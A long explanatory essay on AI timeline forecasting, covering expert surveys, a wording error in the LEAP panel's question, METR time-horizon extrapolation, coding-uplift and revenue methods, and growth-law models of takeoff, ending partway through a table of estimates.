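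The surveys can still measure change because AI Impacts kept the main questions the same, so any bias from the wording should affect each survey in a similar way. The combined date for AI doing every task moved only one year earlier between 2016 and 2022, then 13 years earlier by the autumn of 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. Even the 2023 respondents who saw fixed years, and so gave later dates, expected a wait of 34 years, compared with 37 for the whole 2022 sample.

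### Research tasks and the researchers' own job

The surveys also asked about parts of scientific work. In an earlier version of the 2023 results, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, list these among the few tasks that respondents expected to take more than ten years:

| Task | Years to a 50% chance | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Replicate a good machine-learning paper | 12 | 2035 |
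| Do the research for a good machine-learning paper and write it | 19 | 2042 |
| Prove theorems that top mathematics journals would publish | 22 | 2045 |
| Solve a long-standing problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem | 27 | 2050 |

A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could build a system to do it within a year, whether or not it chose to. The forecast for long-standing problems was much too late, since AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem three years after the survey. The Navier–Stokes agents received further human input, which the question did not allow, so a strict reader could exclude that result. But any long-standing problem would have counted, including the many that OpenAI's model solved the following month.

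The researchers expected their own job to be automated later than any of these tasks. In the 2023 survey, "AI researcher" had the latest date of the four occupations, some time after 2050. The job includes more than writing papers, so a date later than 2042 is reasonable. But "every task" had an even chance by 2047 and must include everything an AI researcher does, so it is much less reasonable to date the job later than that.

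These answers were also unstable. In 2016, respondents who had studied in Europe expected it to take 80 years to automate the job of AI researcher, compared with 109 years for those who had studied in Asia and 124 for those who had studied in North America. Between 2022 and 2023, the expected date for that job moved about 22 years earlier among respondents who were given fixed probabilities, while the date for publishable theorems hardly moved.

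Between 2022 and 2023, researchers came to expect human-level machines 13 years sooner, but their views on takeoff changed much less. In all three surveys, the median respondent saw about an even chance that a standard argument for an intelligence explosion is broadly correct. According to this argument, AI that does nearly all research and development could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. The median chance of a dramatic speed-up within two years of high-level machine intelligence was 20% in each survey.

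AI Impacts has carried out a newer survey, but the results don't seem to have been published. In a forum thread started by AlexChalk (2025), *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, Grace wrote in July 2025 that the results of a 2024 survey "should be out soon". AI Impacts did publish a reanalysis of the 2023 survey in December 2024 and answers to questions about its methods in October 2025. The 2047 and 2116 dates are now more than three years old, so citing either as what AI researchers think in December 2026 is a mistake, however the question was worded.

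### How a share of the panel became a chance

The AI Impacts surveys show that people give different answers to equivalent questions. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel, LEAP, one question but reported the answer to another.

In LEAP's first survey, the experts read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. They then estimated what percentage of LEAP's panelists would, at that time, choose each description as the best match for what had happened. On average they expected 23% to choose "rapid" and 28% to choose "slow". But the institute's announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, said the average expert saw "a 23% chance" of rapid progress.

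This turned a share of people into a probability and dropped the words about the best match. If AI in 2030 falls between the moderate and rapid descriptions, panelists might choose "rapid" as the closer match, even though AI still can't do everything in that description.

Bouchard (2025) raised both problems in November 2025 in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*. The institute quickly accepted the point about the best match. It accepted the point about probability later, after discussions with titotal, a pseudonymous blogger. By 2 December it had corrected the report and the announcement. The corrected wording is that the average expert thinks 23% of LEAP panelists will choose "rapid".

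As titotal explains, there had been three different questions in play:

- The main text of the report gave the result as if the question had been "How likely is rapid progress?"
- A footnote suggested "How likely is it that the panel will choose 'rapid'?"
- The survey itself asked "What share of the panel will choose 'rapid'?"

Take an expert who believes that there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. She thinks the panel will judge the matter fairly well but not perfectly. If progress is rapid, there is a 90% chance that the panel will say so, and if it isn't, there is still a 20% chance that the panel will say "rapid". Her answer to the question in the footnote should be

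0.23 × 0.90 + 0.77 × 0.20 = 0.207 + 0.154 = 0.361,

or about 36%. The panel in this example leans towards "rapid", but the problem doesn't depend on that. If the panel is wrong 10% of the time in either direction, the answer is 28%, still above her real belief. Mistakes of this kind pull every answer towards 50%, because an unlikely event leaves more room for false alarms than for misses.

For the question that the survey really asked, titotal imagines a panel of 57 people. The expert expects 49 of them to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid and 13 if it isn't. LEAP scores the answers by squared error, which means that the best answer is the average of the possible results, weighted by their probabilities:

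0.23 × 49 + 0.77 × 13 = 11.27 + 10.01 = 21.28.

So she should say about 21 panelists, or 37%. (The post gives 20 panelists and 35%, which is the result with 11 instead of 13.) This answer is odd, since she is sure that the real number will be 13 or 49. If LEAP scored answers by their absolute distance from the truth, her best answer would be 13.

We can also work backwards from an answer of 23% to what an expert with the same opinion of the panel must believe.

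| Question | Answer if she believes 23% | Her belief if she answers 23% |
|---|---|---|
| How likely is rapid progress? | 23% | 23% |
| How likely is it that the panel will choose "rapid"? | 36% | 4% |
| What share of the panel will choose "rapid"? | 37% | Almost 0% |

If the real experts had thought about the panel in this way and answered the question exactly as written, the published 23% would have meant they thought rapid progress was almost impossible. They probably didn't, but LEAP never asked what they expected the panel to do in each case, so nobody can convert their answers into probabilities.

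It's also unclear which question respondents thought they were answering. The text ran to three and a half pages, mostly descriptions of the scenarios, with no reminder of the question at the end. David Mathers, one of LEAP's forecasters, admitted misreading the question as asking for the chance that each scenario would get the most votes. If the report itself could mix up the three versions, many respondents probably did too.

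Bouchard compares the question to asking what percentage of volcanologists in 2050 will say that a certain Icelandic volcano has erupted. Either almost all of them will say so, or almost none will. Someone who thinks an eruption has a 51% chance might therefore answer 100%, and someone who thinks it has a 49% chance might answer 0%, though they barely disagree.

The example also shows when the institute's original reading would have been right. A forecaster who worked out the best answer under squared error would give a share equal to the probability of an eruption, 51% or 49%, because the experts are sure to agree about whether one happened and to be correct. Experts on AI are very unlikely to all agree about whether progress was "rapid", and few people work out an optimal scoring strategy during a long survey.

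### Why the institute asked about the panel

The institute chose this awkward question because people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, and then nobody could score a direct forecast. A panel vote produces a definite number to score forecasts against.

Ezra Karger of the institute also argued that the panel as a whole deserves more trust than any one member. A stubborn expert who will say "rapid" whatever happens can still make a useful forecast of what his colleagues will say. But titotal replied that one number can't separate an expert's view of AI from his view of the panel. An expert who expects the panel to be right and sees an even chance of rapid progress would give the same answer as one who thinks the panel will vote at random.

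Karger thought the error had no large effect on the report by Murphy and colleagues, whose main findings each rest on several pieces of evidence. That seems fair, and titotal accepted it. Only one of the 18 questions was flawed, but it was the one most readers cared about, since it came closest to asking whether AI would transform the world by 2030.

LEAP's 2050 forecast for AGI also depends on the panel's agreement, but the question asked for probabilities and dates, so it avoids confusing a share with a probability. Its remaining weakness is that the panel could recognise AGI too early or too late.

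### A "slow" scenario with robots in it

Bouchard had another objection, which the correction didn't address. The slowest scenario on offer was already ambitious. In it, by the end of 2030, AI can:

- write literature reviews at the level of a capable PhD student
- handle about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours
- make a three-minute song as good as a major label's
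- control household robots that load a dishwasher in some homes, though slowly and with occasional help.

The question offered no option for less progress than the "slow" scenario. This risks anchoring, where the numbers or examples in a question pull people's answers towards them. An expert who expected AI to stall might read the scenarios, conclude that informed people regard dishwasher robots as the low end, and raise her forecast. Bouchard considered the "slow" scenario close to AGI, and pointed out that users of the forecasting site Metaculus, who tend to expect fast progress, didn't expect a reliable general household robot until mid-2032.

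Connacher Murphy, who co-wrote the report, replied that an expert who expected less could still choose "slow" as the best match, and that the instructions acknowledged that people might disagree with the descriptions. The institute wanted to keep the question short, and other questions covered a wider range of outcomes. Some respondents thought AI had already reached the "slow" scenario.

Benjamin Tereick, who had recommended a major grant to the institute, argued instead that experts would have given the "slow" scenario most of the weight, rather than only 28%, if they had found it implausibly fast.

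This doesn't answer the objection, because a strong anchor would also have produced a low figure for "slow". Bouchard added that if the figure had been 95%, one could equally have argued that the experts had seen through the wording. No single result can rule out an effect of wording, just as a drug trial without a control group can't show whether the drug worked.

Bouchard was right about the method but probably too sceptical about AI, at least in research. The "slow" scenario also says that AI rarely finds new solutions to difficult problems and that real scientific breakthroughs still come almost entirely from people. In mathematics, AI had passed that point by the end of 2026, four years early. An expert might think the scenario is too slow for mathematics but too fast for household robots, and would then have no good way to answer a question that bundles them together.

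Anchors can change estimates enormously. In a 2023 study by the institute, college graduates estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100. The median was 5% when they answered in per cent. When they answered in the form "1 in X" and were given examples of unlikely events, such as being struck by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. Murphy objected that very small probabilities are a special case, and it would be surprising if an AI timeline moved nearly as much. But the size of the effect was surprising in that study too, and the institute could measure it only because it had tried both forms.

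### Better questions

The simplest improvement is to ask people directly what they believe, even if nobody can score the answer. titotal suggests asking LEAP's experts three things:

- How likely are slow, moderate and rapid progress?
- How likely is each to be the panel's most common answer?
- If progress really is rapid, what share of the panel will say so?

The institute could score the questions about the panel in 2030, and in the meantime it would know what the experts believed about AI. People would also be less likely to mistake one question for another if they saw them side by side.

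Surveys should also test their wording by giving different versions to randomly chosen groups, as AI Impacts does. LEAP could show half its experts a version with an extra scenario in which AI barely improves. If the share for "rapid" stayed at 23%, there would be much less reason for Bouchard's worry, while a fall to 10% would show how much the choice of scenarios had affected the answers. Murphy worried that longer questions tire people and make their answers worse, but random assignment needn't lengthen the survey much for anyone. The drawback is that each group is smaller, so the results are less precise. Murphy said the institute was building tests of framing into LEAP.

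AI Impacts could test whether its warm-up questions cause people to give later dates for occupations than for tasks. It could ask some people about all occupations without the warm-up, and ask others about all tasks after having them think of the hardest one. If the warm-up is responsible, most of the 69-year gap should disappear in the first group, and the second group should give dates much later than 2047.

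People who report a forecast should keep the wording of the question, even when the result is as clumsy as "The average expert expects 23% of the panel to choose 'rapid' as the best match." Few newspapers would print that sentence, but a survey probably asked the wrong question if its result sounds too strange to print in the question's own words.

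## How trends in AI ability are extended to a date

Modellers explain how they reach a date, which survey respondents rarely do. They take a rising measure of AI ability, extend its curve, and read off when it will reach the level they think a milestone requires. The curve so far comes from data, but its future shape and the required level are mostly guesses, and different guesses can move the date by years.

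### What a time horizon measures

Forecasters most often extend the trend in time horizon, a measure that METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). The time horizon is the length of task that AI completes at a given success rate, usually 50%, though LEAP asked about 80%.

METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks as fast as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. AI agents then try the same tasks, several times each. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones:

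p = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ H)ᵇ)

Here p is the AI's chance of success on a task that takes a person t hours, H is the 50% time horizon, and b controls how steeply p falls as tasks get longer. When t equals H, p is one half. If b is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of H, because 1 ÷ (1 + ¼) = 0.8.

H and b fix the whole curve, so the 80% horizon isn't a separate measurement. METR (2026) points out that, oddly, a model can therefore get better at very long tasks and end up with a shorter 80% horizon. Success on the long tasks flattens the fitted curve, which lowers it over the short ones.

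METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the AI usually finishes a task several times faster than a person would, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that it works alone for two hours. It also doesn't mean that the AI can do half of any professional's two-hour jobs, because the test tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, are self-contained, and have answers that a computer can mark. The human times are those of somebody new to the project, such as a freelancer, who needs longer than a person who already knows the code.

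Success is patchy even within these limits. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always completed about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The data are weakest for the longest tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228, including 31 that would take a person at least eight hours. METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the times for the rest. By May 2026, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues used new, harder tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) and estimated time horizons of up to 27 hours for the best public models, with the horizon doubling about every 3.6 months.

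METR (2026) found that correcting one mistake in the curve-fitting cut recent models' time horizons by up to 20%. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times and found that a plausible systematic error could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time, however, changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

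A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, so at 3.6 months per doubling it moves a forecast date by only about four months. But ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people. If it did, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and the doubling time could be wrong too.

### The horizon that equals a researcher

To turn the trend into a date, a forecaster has to decide what time horizon an AI would need to replace a researcher. The table starts from a horizon of 27 hours in November 2026 and uses a working year of 2,000 hours.

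| Horizon needed | Doublings from 27 hours | Date if each takes 3.6 months | Date if each takes 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| A working week (40 hours) | 0.6 | January 2027 | March 2027 |
| A working month (167 hours) | 2.6 | September 2027 | June 2028 |
| A working year | 6.2 | October 2028 | July 2030 |
| Ten working years | 9.5 | September 2029 | June 2032 |

METR's data aren't enough to determine which row is right. A doctoral student may spend years on a single project, which suggests one of the lower rows, but most of that project consists of shorter pieces that an AI could do one at a time.

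According to *The “Length” of “Horizons”*, METR once suggested that a horizon of tens of hours might be enough to automate AI R&D substantially. Public models have now reached that range, but AI companies still employ researchers. The essay also gives a reason to doubt that length is the right measure of ability. Isaac Newton and James Watt were far more productive than most people, but it is hard to see in what sense their minds had longer time horizons.

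*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, 2026) shows how much depends on this guess. In April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo cut the 80% horizon required for an automated coder from three years to one because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him so much. On a steady trend with his doubling time of four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months. Opus 4.6 was also one of the new points on the trend, so it affected the forecast by raising the curve as well as by lowering the required horizon.

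Another difficulty is that METR's main tasks leave out a lot of the work involved in research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Companies' own figures for everyday research are lower as well. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. This implies a 50% horizon of perhaps two or three hours for the company's internal work, about a tenth of METR's 27 hours. If both horizons doubled every 3.6 months, a tenfold gap would delay the projected date by a year.

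*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) finds a much bigger gap at 80% success, where METR-style estimates are 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. The 80% comparison is harder to interpret, because some real tasks may be impossible. If a quarter were, even a perfect system would succeed only 75% of the time and have no 80% horizon. Naam's finding about growth is more worrying for anyone who extends METR's curve. OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations implied, and if that continues, the delay will be much longer than a year.

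### Steady doublings or ever shorter ones

On a steady exponential, every doubling takes the same time. Some forecasters instead use what they call a superexponential curve, on which each doubling is shorter than the last. Suppose the next doubling takes d months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. All the doublings that will ever happen then take

d + 0.9d + 0.81d + … = 10d.

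If the next doubling takes 3.6 months, the horizon becomes infinite after 36 months, in November 2029. The forecast for a one-year horizon moves from October 2028 to April 2028, and the one for a ten-year horizon moves from September 2029 to October 2028. Every target is reached before the end of 2029, so the choice of target hardly affects the forecast date.

One argument for such a curve is that somebody who can run a one-year project probably needs few new skills to run a two-year project, so later doublings may be easier than earlier ones. Another is that if people can handle projects of any length, an AI that equals them must have an infinite horizon, which a steady exponential never reaches. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* questions whether people can do this, because they also fail more often as tasks get longer and harder. If skilled people succeeded at only 30% of difficult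 year-long tasks, an AI could match them with a 50% horizon of less than a year. The fixed 50% bar would then make AI look worse than it is compared with people, but AI could catch up without the curve bending upwards.

The other argument for shortening the doublings is that AI speeds up the research that improves AI. This is the feedback loop behind an intelligence explosion, so a modeller who shortens the doublings for this reason has assumed that takeoff is already under way and can't use the resulting early date as evidence for a fast takeoff. If the model has a separate equation for AI's contribution to research, as models of takeoff do, it may count the feedback twice.

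METR prefers an exponential curve, which fitted the data for models released between 2019 and March 2025 much better than either a straight line or a hyperbola, a curve that becomes infinite at a fixed date. But the doubling time has shortened. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, it is 196 days measured from 2019, 131 days from 2023, and 89 days from 2024.

These figures could reflect a trend that keeps accelerating or one that sped up once. *METR Time Horizons* favours a single, temporary speed-up. It links the faster pace to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems with checkable answers, and expects progress to slow once this training takes up a sizable share of companies' computing budgets. Companies can multiply that share quickly only while it is small. The November doubling time of 3.6 months (about 110 days) also fits a single speed-up better, because continued acceleration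 should by then have brought the doubling time below 89 days. This is only weak evidence, since METR had changed the tasks.

Steady extrapolation has a decent short-term record. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, by a METR researcher, describes a forecast made in early 2026, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours. The old trend implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year, and the researcher forecast 24 in case the newer, faster pace was real. A month later, 24 hours already seemed too low. But public models were at 27 hours in November, though on different tasks, so the forecast was quite close.

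### titotal's critique of AI 2027

AI 2027, published in April 2025, included a timeline model that gave substantial weight to the possibility that each doubling would take less time than the last. In June, the blogger titotal, who later criticized LEAP's question about rapid progress in detail, published a long critique of the model's equations and code.

Criticism focused mainly on the superexponential curve. In its central version, AI had an 80% horizon of 15 minutes in March 2025, the first doubling took 4.5 months, and each later doubling took 10% less time than the one before. The horizon therefore became infinite after 45 months. titotal objected that the starting point makes almost no difference on such a curve. The table shows the months needed to reach a horizon of one working month.

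| Horizon at the start | Steady doublings | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 42 months | 28 months |
| One millisecond | 131 months | 43 months |

On the steady curve, an AI that could only do tasks that take a human a millisecond would be more than seven years behind one that could do tasks that take a quarter of an hour. On the other curve, it would be only 15 months behind, so measurements of how good AI is today have little effect on that curve's forecast.

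titotal also argued that the modellers had not properly checked the curve against METR's historical data, and had given little reason to expect its shape. Even the option labelled "exponential" wasn't steady, because the model separately increased the pace of progress to allow for AI's help with research. With so few data points, several other curves fitted about as well and gave very different dates.

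Lifland replied for himself and Kokotajlo. He accepted that the model had some mistakes, said they would fix most of them, and offered titotal a $500 bounty. But they still considered superhuman coders by 2027 a serious possibility, defended publishing a rough model, and challenged critics to produce a better one.

Flaws in an argument for an early date are not evidence that the date will be late, and AI has since progressed quickly. But titotal was right about the mathematics, and a reader who trusted the model because it contained equations would have been misled. Lifland had not fully trusted it either, and his median for a superhuman coder was 2030, while the model's was December 2028. The AI Futures Project replaced the model at the end of 2025. With Lifland's inputs, the new one gave a date about two years later, even for a slightly easier milestone.

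### Extending the speed-up instead

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project shifted most of its weight from time horizons to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. Its forecasters had struggled to say what horizon an automated coder would have, or even whether any finite horizon would be enough. They also disagreed strongly about how far the horizon curve bends.

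Their simple version of the new method assumes that the gain, meaning uplift minus 1, grows exponentially. (An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the gain is then zero.) The time to an automated coder is

months = doubling time × log₂((target uplift − 1) ÷ (present uplift − 1)).

Kokotajlo estimated a present uplift of 2, a target of 20 and a doubling time of five months. The gain, which is the uplift minus 1, has to rise from 1 to 19, and that takes log₂ 19, or about 4.25, doublings. At five months each, that is about 21 months, so the automated coder arrives in May 2028.

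| Present uplift | Target uplift | Months per doubling | Months to automated coder | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 5 | 21 | May 2028 |
| 2 | 32 | 5 | 25 | September 2028 |
| 1.2 | 20 | 5 | 33 | May 2029 |
| 1.04 | 20 | 5 | 44 | April 2030 |
| 2 | 20 | 3.5 | 15 | November 2027 |
| 4 | 20 | 3.5 | 9 | May 2027 |

The target of 32 comes from the group's full model. Kokotajlo used 20 because the full model does not account for AI's ability to complete some coding tasks by less efficient routes than a person would take. The method has the advantage of being less sensitive to the choice of target than a time-horizon forecast is. Choosing between 20 and 32 moves the date by less than four months, whereas choosing between a working month and ten working years moves a time-horizon forecast by two years.

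However, uplift is harder to measure than a time horizon. The forecast date is now determined by present uplift and its doubling time, and reasonable values for them give dates from 2027 to 2030. The full model also makes each doubling shorter as the automated coder gets close, though its forecasters think this matters much less for uplift than for time horizons.

### What staff report and what METR measured

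The highest estimates of uplift come from the people who use the tools. In surveys of Anthropic's staff, reported coding uplift rose from 1.25 times to 4 times in the seven months to April 2026. The gain above 1 grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, which means it doubled about every two months. The AI Futures Project lengthened this doubling time to about 3.5 months because Anthropic's Mythos model was well ahead of the company's usual trend. Kokotajlo then raised it to five months, partly out of respect for colleagues who thought progress was slower.

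METR has reason to distrust such reports. In a trial in early 2025, it randomly decided whether experienced open-source developers could use AI for each task. The developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower. A later METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2. METR thinks this is too low because developers who expected AI to be useful were less likely to take part.

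AI slowed down skilled developers in the trial even though its time horizon was already close to an hour. Part of the explanation is that time horizons rely on automatic tests, and METR (2025) finds that AI does substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole. METR studied 18 real tasks from two of the projects in the trial, which had taken the projects' maintainers between 20 minutes and four hours. Code can pass every test and still need a lot of tidying before anyone would want to keep it.

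Exaggeration in the surveys may do less harm than expected. If Anthropic's staff always report three times the true gain, the present level is wrong but the doubling time is still correct. Correcting the level adds log₂ 3, or about 1.6, doublings, which makes the forecast date about eight months later if each doubling takes five months. If the exaggeration has been growing, perhaps because enthusiasm for AI became fashionable at the company, the doubling time is wrong too, and the error could be much larger.

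The open-source figures also measure different people using different tools, and AI has improved a great deal since the first trial. For August 2026, a present uplift of 2 was a sensible compromise between a survey and a trial that don't agree, but nobody had measured that value.

### From faster coding to faster research

Coding is only part of research, so a gain in coding produces a smaller gain in research. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time on code, and their output depends equally on code and on everything else. If everything else stays the same, their output is proportional to the square root of the amount of code they produce, so eight times the code makes them √8, or about 2.8, times as productive.

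The company's progress rises by less again, because its experiments need computing power as well as researchers. Under a rough rule proposed by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45.

If computing power stays the same, 2.8 times the labour produces 2.8^0.55, or about 1.8, times the progress, so an eightfold increase in code less than doubles the pace.

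Even this estimate may be too high, because AI tends to write longer code and people use it for things they wouldn't otherwise have bothered to build. If only half of Anthropic's code output counts, the true increase is fourfold, researchers are twice as productive, and progress is about 1.5 times as fast. But the calculation assumes that AI gives no help with reading, planning or analysing results, which is surely too pessimistic. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI similarly expects its overall progress to lag behind its growth in code and experiments, because research has many other bottlenecks.

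Lifland and colleagues also argue that progress 1.7 times as fast matters much more than staff who are 1.7 times as productive. By Greenblatt's rule, progress that fast would require staff to be about 2.6 times as productive. The uplift formula therefore gives a date for an automated coder, and a forecast of when AI will outdo researchers has to add the time needed to automate the rest of their work.

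### Revenue and a written scenario

The AI Futures Project also extends the trend in the leading AI developer's revenue. It first relates revenue to the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. Revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 points, and the index has recently risen about 15 points a year. The forecasters then guess how much the company would earn when it first had an automated coder.

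If the leading company earns $50 billion a year and the automated coder corresponds to revenue of $1 trillion a year, revenue has to grow twentyfold. That takes about 16 months if revenue grows tenfold each year, and 22 months if it grows fivefold. The forecasters expected growth to slow, and mostly assumed it would be fivefold to sevenfold a year.

Revenue is good evidence that AI is useful and is harder to fake than a survey answer. But it also depends on prices, competition and how much computing power the company sets aside for customers. A company could build an automated coder and keep it for its own research, and then the milestone would not show up in sales. The revenue that would mark this milestone is also at least as uncertain as the horizon that equals a researcher, since no company has ever sold an automated coder.

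Another method compares events with a written scenario. AI 2027 describes month by month how its writers thought AI might develop, so they can check whether real events are keeping pace. In April 2026, Kokotajlo put the pace at roughly 65% of the scenario's. By August the group's estimate was 70–90%, depending on which measures it included and how it combined them. An event that the scenario places 20 months after publication would take about 27 months at 75% of the scenario's pace and 33 months at 60%. The group estimates that at those rates an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027 or early 2028.

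The grading involves some awkward choices. Public concern about AI was the scenario's least accurate prediction, but readers pointed out that such concern doesn't speed up AI progress, and leaving it out would have given an earlier date. The score for uplift fell partly because the forecasters had lowered their estimate of uplift at the start of the scenario. They also decided that the Chinese government had probably not consolidated the country's AI projects as the scenario described, and it is not obvious how to convert that result into months.

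In AI 2027, progress speeds up sharply once AI takes over AI research. A forecaster who uses the pace so far to date the rest of the scenario, by playing it at 75% speed, still assumes that this acceleration will happen, just a little later. Events can match the scenario closely up to that point without providing much evidence about whether the acceleration will follow.

### Whether agreement between methods counts

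In August, Kokotajlo was struck that time horizons, uplift and revenue all gave basically the same date for an automated coder, and that the comparison with AI 2027 gave a similar one. Kokotajlo had guessed the inputs before calculating the results, and became somewhat more confident because the results agreed.

Using several methods should raise confidence less if they tend to be wrong together. Suppose each of four methods has a typical error of two years. If the errors are unrelated, the average of the four has a typical error of only one year. If the correlation between any two errors is 0.8, the average still has a typical error of about 1.8 years, so the three extra methods add little.

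The correlation between the methods is probably high. The same few models, especially Anthropic's, lengthened the horizon, impressed the surveyed staff and brought in the revenue. If those models are better at coding than at the rest of research, all the methods will be too optimistic about research in the same way. One person chose both the doubling times and the targets, and somebody who expects an automated coder in 2028 will tend to find inputs that lead to 2028 plausible. The group acknowledged that it might have favored such inputs unconsciously, and that Lifland had seen results from the simple uplift formula before choosing its inputs.

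The gap between the two forecasters is a further reason to doubt that the data fix the date. In April 2026, Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder was mid-2028 and Lifland's was mid-2030, although they used the same data and model and almost the same doubling time. A reader noted in August that their forecasts for TED-AI had not converged either, and Lifland agreed that this was somewhat concerning. Their agreement on the model and doubling time also did little to keep their forecasts stable. Less than three months later, a new estimate of how fast Anthropic was progressing led the whole group to forecast a superhuman AI researcher in 2027.

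## How models of takeoff turn automated research into dates

Forecasters can date an automated coder by extrapolation, but they need a model of takeoff to date later milestones such as superintelligence, because by then AI would be doing much of the research that improves AI. The model estimates how fast AI would progress once research is automated, and from that, when each milestone would arrive. Two people who agree on when the automated coder will arrive can still differ by years on superintelligence if they disagree about how much AI progress speeds up further progress.

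### The feedback loop

Better AI makes the workforce that does AI research larger and more skilled, which in turn leads to better AI. If a new model needs half the computing power for the same work, for example, a company can run twice as many copies on the chips it already has.

Chan and colleagues estimate how big this workforce could get. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. Tokens are the fragments of words that language models read and write. In one set of AI research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, so Chan and colleagues count that as one researcher's working day. Dividing 10 trillion by 500,000 gives 20 million researchers, though this could be ten times too high or too low. The leading companies employ thousands. Chan and colleagues assume that an AI as good as an expert would cost no more to run than the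 models of 2026.

A feedback loop doesn't have to cause an explosion. Better computer chips, for example, have long powered better tools for designing chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) distinguishes ordinary feedback, which most technologies have, from "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI keeps speeding up its own progress even if nobody adds staff or chips. Researchers use models of takeoff to estimate whether the loop is strong enough for that.

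### A growth law for AI software

The usual formula comes from the economics of innovation. Let A be the quality of AI software and E the amount of research labour. Leaving out a constant, the software improves at the rate

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ.

The number λ (lambda) measures how much extra labour helps. If λ is 1, twice the labour produces twice the progress. If researchers duplicate each other's work, λ is lower. The number β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, which is what people usually mean by the pace of progress:

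growth rate = E^λ ÷ A^β.

While people do all the research, E depends on how many of them a company employs. If λ and β are both 1, each doubling of software quality halves the growth rate unless the company also doubles its staff.

Once AI does all the research, E depends on A. Software that is twice as efficient runs twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so E = kA for some constant k, and

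growth rate = k^λ × A^(λ−β).

The returns to research effort, r, are the ratio λ ÷ β. If r is above 1, the growth rate rises as the software improves and progress accelerates, but if r is below 1, progress fades.

This derivation works best for gains in efficiency. If a new model is more capable rather than cheaper to run, the modeller has to assume that the gain in capability is equivalent to adding a proportional number of researchers, an assumption Chan and colleagues admit is questionable.

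### The same r at different speeds

Whether progress accelerates depends on r, but how fast it accelerates depends on the difference λ − β and on the pace at the start. Chan and colleagues use λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.39 and the difference is 0.39. Each doubling of A then multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, and the next doubling takes only 76% as long. It takes about 8.5 doublings for the pace to rise tenfold. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take

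4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) ÷ (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months.

After about a year and a half, progress that would have taken a year at the starting pace would take five weeks. The table repeats the calculation with the same r but different inputs.

| λ | β | r | First doubling | Time until the pace is ten times faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 1.39 | 4.5 months | 17 months |
| 1.00 | 0.72 | 1.39 | 4.5 months | 23 months |
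| 1.40 | 1.01 | 1.39 | 9 months | 34 months |
| 1.00 | 0.72 | 1.39 | 9 months | 46 months |

The λ of 1.40 in the second row means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. Economists normally assume that extra researchers get in each other's way and that λ is at most 1. The figure may be high because more computing power produced some of the historical progress attributed to researchers.

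Under this law, A becomes infinite in a finite time, as the superexponential curves for time horizons do. With the inputs in the first row, this takes about 19 months. Nobody expects A to become infinite, but a forecaster who trusts the formula will put every later milestone before then.

### How well anyone knows r

In an Epoch AI article, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated r from the history of three subfields of AI research. Their central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9, but only one of the three 90% intervals lies entirely above 1. Chan and colleagues averaged the underlying values of λ and β for their calculation.

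Over a period of steady growth, r is roughly the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research labour. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, estimates that efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year and research labour about 2.4-fold. On a logarithmic scale, these rates are 0.92 and 0.86, which gives an r of 1.07. Tadepalli compares this with earlier estimates, including those by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden and by Ege Erdil and colleagues. The ranges in the table aren't all the same kind of interval.

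| Estimate | Field | Central r | Range |
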